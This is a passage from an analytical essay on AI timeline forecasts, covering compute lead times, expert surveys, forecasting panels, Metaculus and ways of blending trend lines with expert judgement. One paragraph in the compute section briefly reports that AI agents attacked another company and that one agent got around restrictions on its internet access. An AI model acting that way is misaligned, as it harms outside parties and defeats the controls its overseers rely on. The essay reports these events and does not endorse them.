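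Limits on power and chips would flatten the line. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains how growth could slow even before either runs out. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore adds roughly a year of waiting. Investors also wait longer to find out whether the last expansion paid off. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

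This slowdown isn't yet visible at the largest companies. Epoch AI's forecast started from growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, whose spending then tripled in 2026. Epoch AI also found that the size of the largest AI data centre doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026. Customers want more than the companies can supply, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for the output of AI models is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. Past warnings about chips are also a reason to be cautious about predicting a slowdown. Moravec recalled that experienced engineers had predicted an end to miniaturization in the mid-1970s, shortly before progress sped up. But those engineers were worried about physical limits, not the time it takes to get a permit and build a power station.

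Developers can also pause their work deliberately. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and using its most capable models with tools. Even so, Epoch AI had tested a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

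If progress pauses for two weeks and then resumes at its old pace, the crossing date moves by only two weeks, which is a small change when the date is years away. Permanent restrictions could delay it far more. If new safety requirements halved the rate of progress, a crossing ten years away would become twenty years away.

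## What experts and forecasting panels say, and how they weigh trend lines

A forecaster who doubts that a trend will last, or who doesn't know what level on the trend line would mean matching humans in every occupation, can ask people who work on AI. Hanson asked roughly fifteen researchers how far their fields had come. AI Impacts has asked thousands of researchers when machines will be able to do everything human workers do.

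### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round of the survey. In 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. They asked most of them about HLMI (every task) and a smaller group about FAOL (every occupation). Later rounds kept nearly the same questions. According to Grace's *FAQ*, the biggest change was that, from 2023 onwards, AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two.

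| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The date in the table is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. People often call these dates the experts' medians, but they are not the middle of the individual answers.

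*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey round, in which the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. Adding new publication venues to the survey didn't seem to affect opinion much, so the likelier cause is ChatGPT's rapid spread and the release of GPT-4 that year. In the peer-reviewed version, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates.

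The newest results were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, about 10% of the recipients replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

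### Why two similar questions give such different dates

Since occupations consist of tasks, FAOL should not come after HLMI, yet the surveys have put it 56 to 104 years later. Grace and colleagues admitted that they didn't know why. They suggested several possible reasons:

- Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who expects a war or a long ban on AI might therefore give a later date for FAOL.
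- Before the FAOL question, people estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to go. Thinking about a hard case may push the final answer later.
- People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may picture employers actually replacing workers, although the question asks only whether machines could do the work.

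The second reason fits the answers in the 2023 round fairly well. When asked for an occupation that would be among the last, respondents most often named one in computing or mathematics, like their own. Physical work seems a weaker explanation. Researchers in that round expected that a machine would be able to wire a new house 17 years later, and to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper 19 years later. They therefore did not treat manual skill as the last obstacle when asked about it directly.

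A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the year in which a milestone reaches a given probability, and the other half for the probability that it happens by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but in 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers. The median respondent in the first group gave 20 years for a 50% chance, while the second group's median probability of HLMI within 20 years was 30%.

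The forecast also depends on how the answers are analyzed. Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers, took medians instead of averages, and arrived at a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also showed that the experts disagreed widely. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, one large group of answers was near zero and another was near 100%, so few experts gave an answer close to the average.

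A writer can therefore cite 2047, 2073 or 2116 from the 2023 survey without misquoting it. The HLMI and FAOL dates are 69 years apart, more than three times the 19 years by which the HLMI date has moved since 2016. If the respondents had a stable estimate in mind, the wording should not have mattered this much, and it is hard to see how any of these dates could be treated as a measurement accurate to within a decade. In 2016, answers also varied with where respondents had studied as undergraduates (30 years for Asia, 74 for North America), but not with their seniority or citation counts.

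The change from round to round is more informative because the wording stayed the same. Both dates have moved earlier in each round since 2022. Whichever question is better, HLMI or FAOL, this is decent evidence that researchers find recent progress faster than they had expected.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI). For this question, AGI means a commercial AI system that meets two conditions:

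1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

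People can easily leave out the condition, that AGI comes at all, when they repeat the 2050 date. Multiplying the 80% chance of AGI this century by the 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all gives a 40% chance by 2050. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but it shows that "experts expect AGI in 2050" overstates the forecast.

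The question also asks about agreement among panellists. *Introducing LEAP*, a forum discussion of the panel, records that the Institute had presented a similar question as a plain probability in an earlier report. After a critic objected, the Institute corrected the text to give the share of panellists that the average expert thought would choose a given description of AI progress. The distinction also matters for AGI, because panellists could argue about a system for years after it met the definition, or accept one that fell short.

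Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a looser standard than matching humans in every occupation. The sample is small, and the news outlet that ran the poll is not a research group. Still, when a fifth of respondents say AGI already exists and others expect it years or decades from now, much of their disagreement must be about what counts as AGI.

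The Institute's and AI Impacts' dates are also hard to reconcile. HLMI includes physical tasks and has a stricter limit on cost, so it should arrive after the Institute's AGI. But AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI in 2042, while the Institute's experts put AGI in 2050, even assuming it comes this century. The two groups contain different people, and requiring agreement may add some years, but neither difference clearly explains why HLMI is forecast to come first.

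### Where the panel departs from METR's trend

The Institute also asked the panel about METR's time horizons, this time at an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That forecast roughly matches the slowest of METR's trend lines. If 1.5 hours doubled every 196 days, METR's rate since 2019, it would grow to 3.7 hours by then. At METR's rate since 2023, it would grow to 5.8 hours. The comparison is approximate because METR calculated both rates for a 50% success rate.

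After that, both groups expected slower progress than the slow line predicts. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, whereas the slow line reaches eight hours in August 2027. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours some time in 2030 is only 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would take roughly two and a half to three years. The superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, closer to the line but still later.

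These experts evidently thought a trend was a fair guide for a few months but a poor one after that. Some may have expected computing power to grow more slowly. Others may have wanted a wide margin for error, which pushes the median later when progress could come decades late but only a few years early. Such caution would be sensible, but it would make the median date a poor guide to the pace they thought most likely.

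On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos to its chart, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That almost reached the experts' forecast for the end of December.

### The Metaculus forecasts

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which gives more weight to people who have been right before. It has two popular questions on general AI. The easier one requires a system that can pass a US college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires expert-level answers on any subject, success in programming interviews and the assembly of a Lego set. Both also require passing a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person. These requirements are easier to meet than HLMI, though forecasters on another Metaculus question expected only one to five years between meeting them and beating humans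 at everything.

Asterisk traced the early history of the easier question. The forecast date started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared, rose by about 15 years, and fell again around April 2022. Many forecasters attributed the last fall to PaLM, a Google language model that used methods similar to GPT-3's with more computing power. One of them said the results had been predictable from known scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its computing power, but that seeing the laws hold still removed some uncertainty. These forecasters had thus changed their dates because a trend line had continued, which is a reasonable way to use one, although others on the site complained that the dates should have been early all along.

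The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 then hardly moved the forecast. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. In 2022 the two dates were already in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and they have been much steadier since. That is better than the earlier swings of twenty years, though steady forecasts can still be wrong.

### How accurate the experts have been

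Nobody can check a forecast for 2042 yet. But the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a history essay, and the forecast dates for many of them have passed.

Asterisk graded the experts' forecasts in 2023 and called their record "just right". Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. Only one milestone, for the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the experts' 90% range, because they had been too confident that machines would beat the best human players by then. The experts had forecast that AI would be able to write a history essay in 2023, and Asterisk judged that year that it could.

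That success depends partly on how one summarises the answers. In their report on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues gave a forecast of 2026 for high-school essays, which was three years too late. Their average included people who had been asked for probabilities by fixed years, and that version of the question usually produces later dates.

The 2022 round looks much worse. Asterisk counted nine milestones that had come earlier than the new forecasts and none that had come later. The count exaggerates the problem, because none of the forecast dates had arrived at the time of grading, so no milestone could yet have been late. But the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming as early as they did. Three had happened before the survey, including a 2019 victory over leading human poker players, which the experts forecast for 2027. ChatGPT achieved five others about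 three months after the survey, and the experts had expected those to take four to ten years.

According to Asterisk, people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem and give about the same number whenever they are asked. The typical forecast moved three years later in the six years between the two rounds. That is halfway between no change, which we should expect if respondents had estimated a date and learned nothing new, and the full six years, which we should expect if they only had a sense of how far away it was. On this account, the 2016 panel did well partly because events happened to come after about the number of years that sounded right.

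The experts were also poor at predicting which tasks would come first, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between their predicted order and the actual one. They were too optimistic about laundry, expecting machines to fold it as well as the best humans by about 2021. They were far too pessimistic about mathematics. The 2016 panel didn't expect a machine to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, until 2051. In 2022, a new panel predicted this would happen 24 years earlier. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that by the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 had solved 24% of FrontierMath, whose problems typically take expert mathematicians hours or days.

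The o3 result also surprised amateur and professional AI forecasters. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Before OpenAI announced o3, their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 achieved at the end of 2024.

Accuracy on short-term forecasts has not so far shown whose long-term dates to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's test scores and still give long-term dates that are decades apart if they disagree about whether high scores will lead to machines that can replace workers. The Threshold premise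 leaves that question open.

In another 2026 report, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, and the time-horizon forecast fits that conclusion. The record since 2022 is therefore some reason to move expert dates earlier for the kind of work that benchmarks test, such as programming and mathematics. It is a much weaker reason to move them earlier for all occupations, because the clearest cases of excessive optimism include a physical task.

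### Simple extrapolation against expert judgement

The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared experts' political forecasts with simple statistical methods over many years. Grace and colleagues summarised his 2005 book as finding that the experts did worse than crude extrapolation. Defenders of trend lines can reasonably cite this when told to defer to experts.

The finding carries over best to questions about a quantity that people have measured for years, such as what METR's time horizon will be next spring. The crude method is a reasonable starting point for these questions, and the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours doesn't suggest that expert judgement improved on it. Grace and colleagues added that long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular, which should make extrapolation work better in technology than in politics.

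Tetlock's comparison is much less informative about the date of full automation, because nobody has a long series of past values to extend. A forecaster can extend a trend in another quantity, such as time horizon, but someone must then choose the level at which machines would match all workers. That choice is the sort of expert judgement that did badly in Tetlock's study. An expert who says 2098 and a forecaster who chooses a time-horizon threshold are both guessing, because they lack the same data.

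Experts can also use extrapolation. Averaging many people's forecasts usually beats picking one person's at random because it removes errors that differ from person to person. It doesn't remove errors that most of them share, such as a habit of predicting that hard problems will be solved in a few decades.

### How the authors of AI 2027 adjusted a trend

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become far more capable than humans within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote it with colleagues at the AI Futures Project. METR published its chart when the text was nearly finished, so the scenario isn't based mainly on the chart. But the forecast behind the scenario extends METR's trend with three adjustments, which one of the scenario's authors listed in the discussion of *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*. They allow for a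 faster recent doubling time of about four months, further acceleration, and research help from AI systems that are not yet as good as the best programmers.

An example shows how much such adjustments can do. An AI system with a time horizon of one hour needs 7.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. The 10% and 25% in this table are invented:

| Assumption | Time to reach a working month |
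|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 196 days | 48 months |
| Each doubling takes 4 months | 30 months |
| The first takes 4 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before | 22 months |
| In addition, AI assistance makes research 25% faster throughout | 17 months |

Under the third assumption, the waiting times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into 40 months, so the exact threshold would hardly matter. That would solve a serious problem with trend lines, but the result depends entirely on the assumed 10%, which no short series can establish.

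The adjustments may also overlap. The forum post raises the possibility that METR's chart already includes the effect of AI coding assistants between 2023 and 2025, and it must include whatever effect they had. Adding a further speed-up is justified only if the assistance keeps growing. The faster recent doubling time may itself be an early sign of that growth, in which case the forecaster has counted it twice. This objection doesn't refute the adjustments, but each one needs its own evidence.

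Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, said that METR's chart had made him feel "slightly relieved". He had started the project with a median of 2027 for AGI, and METR's plain extrapolation put one-month tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. His median moved to 2028, but mostly for reasons other than the chart. *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, confirms the change and adds that other members of the team had later medians. It suggests reading the scenario as something like an 80th-percentile fast case.

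The team's later dates show how much the method depends on judgement. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. Much of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding. In a 2026 update, the project reported slightly shorter timelines and still used METR's time horizons to help date the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By November, the project had published another update, which is listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) under a title saying that the "intelligence explosion" will probably happen in 2027 after all.

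These forecasts concern different events, so they don't form a single series. But one team that publishes its assumptions and revises them in public has moved its dates by several years in both directions within about two years. Revising often is much better than stubbornness, and changes this large suggest that any one of the dates needs a margin of error of at least several years.

### Mixing a trend with expert judgement

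A forecaster who fully trusts neither the trend line nor the experts can take a weighted average of their probabilities. Suppose the trend line predicts a crossing date of 2035, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of three years. Its 90% interval runs from 2030 to 2040, which is just narrow enough to count as confident. For the experts, we can use the Institute's figures of 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. We also assume that AGI arrives between 2026 and 2100, and spread the probability evenly within each interval between these dates. Averaging the two distributions requires assuming that they describe the same event, which favors the trend line.

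With equal weights, the chance by 2040 is the average of 95% from the trend and 27% from the experts, or 61%. Repeating this for other years gives the whole mixture:

| Weight on the experts | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 10 years |
| 10% | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 | 20 years |
| 20% | 2030 | 2036 | 2065 | 35 years |
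| 50% | 2029 | 2037 | 2086 | 57 years |
| 100% | 2029 | 2050 | 2093 | 64 years |

The median barely moves until the experts' distribution gets most of the weight, but a weight of only 10% doubles the width of the interval. Anyone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the experts' distribution is the better one can't justify keeping the ten-year interval, even if they prefer the trend line.

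When two forecasts are both sound and their errors are independent, averaging them should give a more precise result than mixing them. If each has a standard deviation of three years, their average has a standard deviation of 2.1 years. A mixture is more suitable when one source may be badly wrong, which is the more realistic worry with a trend-line date of 2035 and an expert date of 2050.

Experts have seen the trend charts, so their forecasts are not independent of the trend lines, and agreement between the two confirms very little. If the errors of the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, their average has a standard deviation of 2.8 years, only slightly lower than that of either estimate alone.

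Mixing expert forecasts with the trend can count the trend twice. If the experts had already given the trend half the weight in their own forecasts, averaging those forecasts equally with the trend would raise its weight to three-quarters. Surveys could reduce the problem by asking people for a date before showing them any chart, and again afterwards. Kokotajlo gave a little of this information about his own forecast when he said which way METR's chart had moved it and that most of the change had come from elsewhere.
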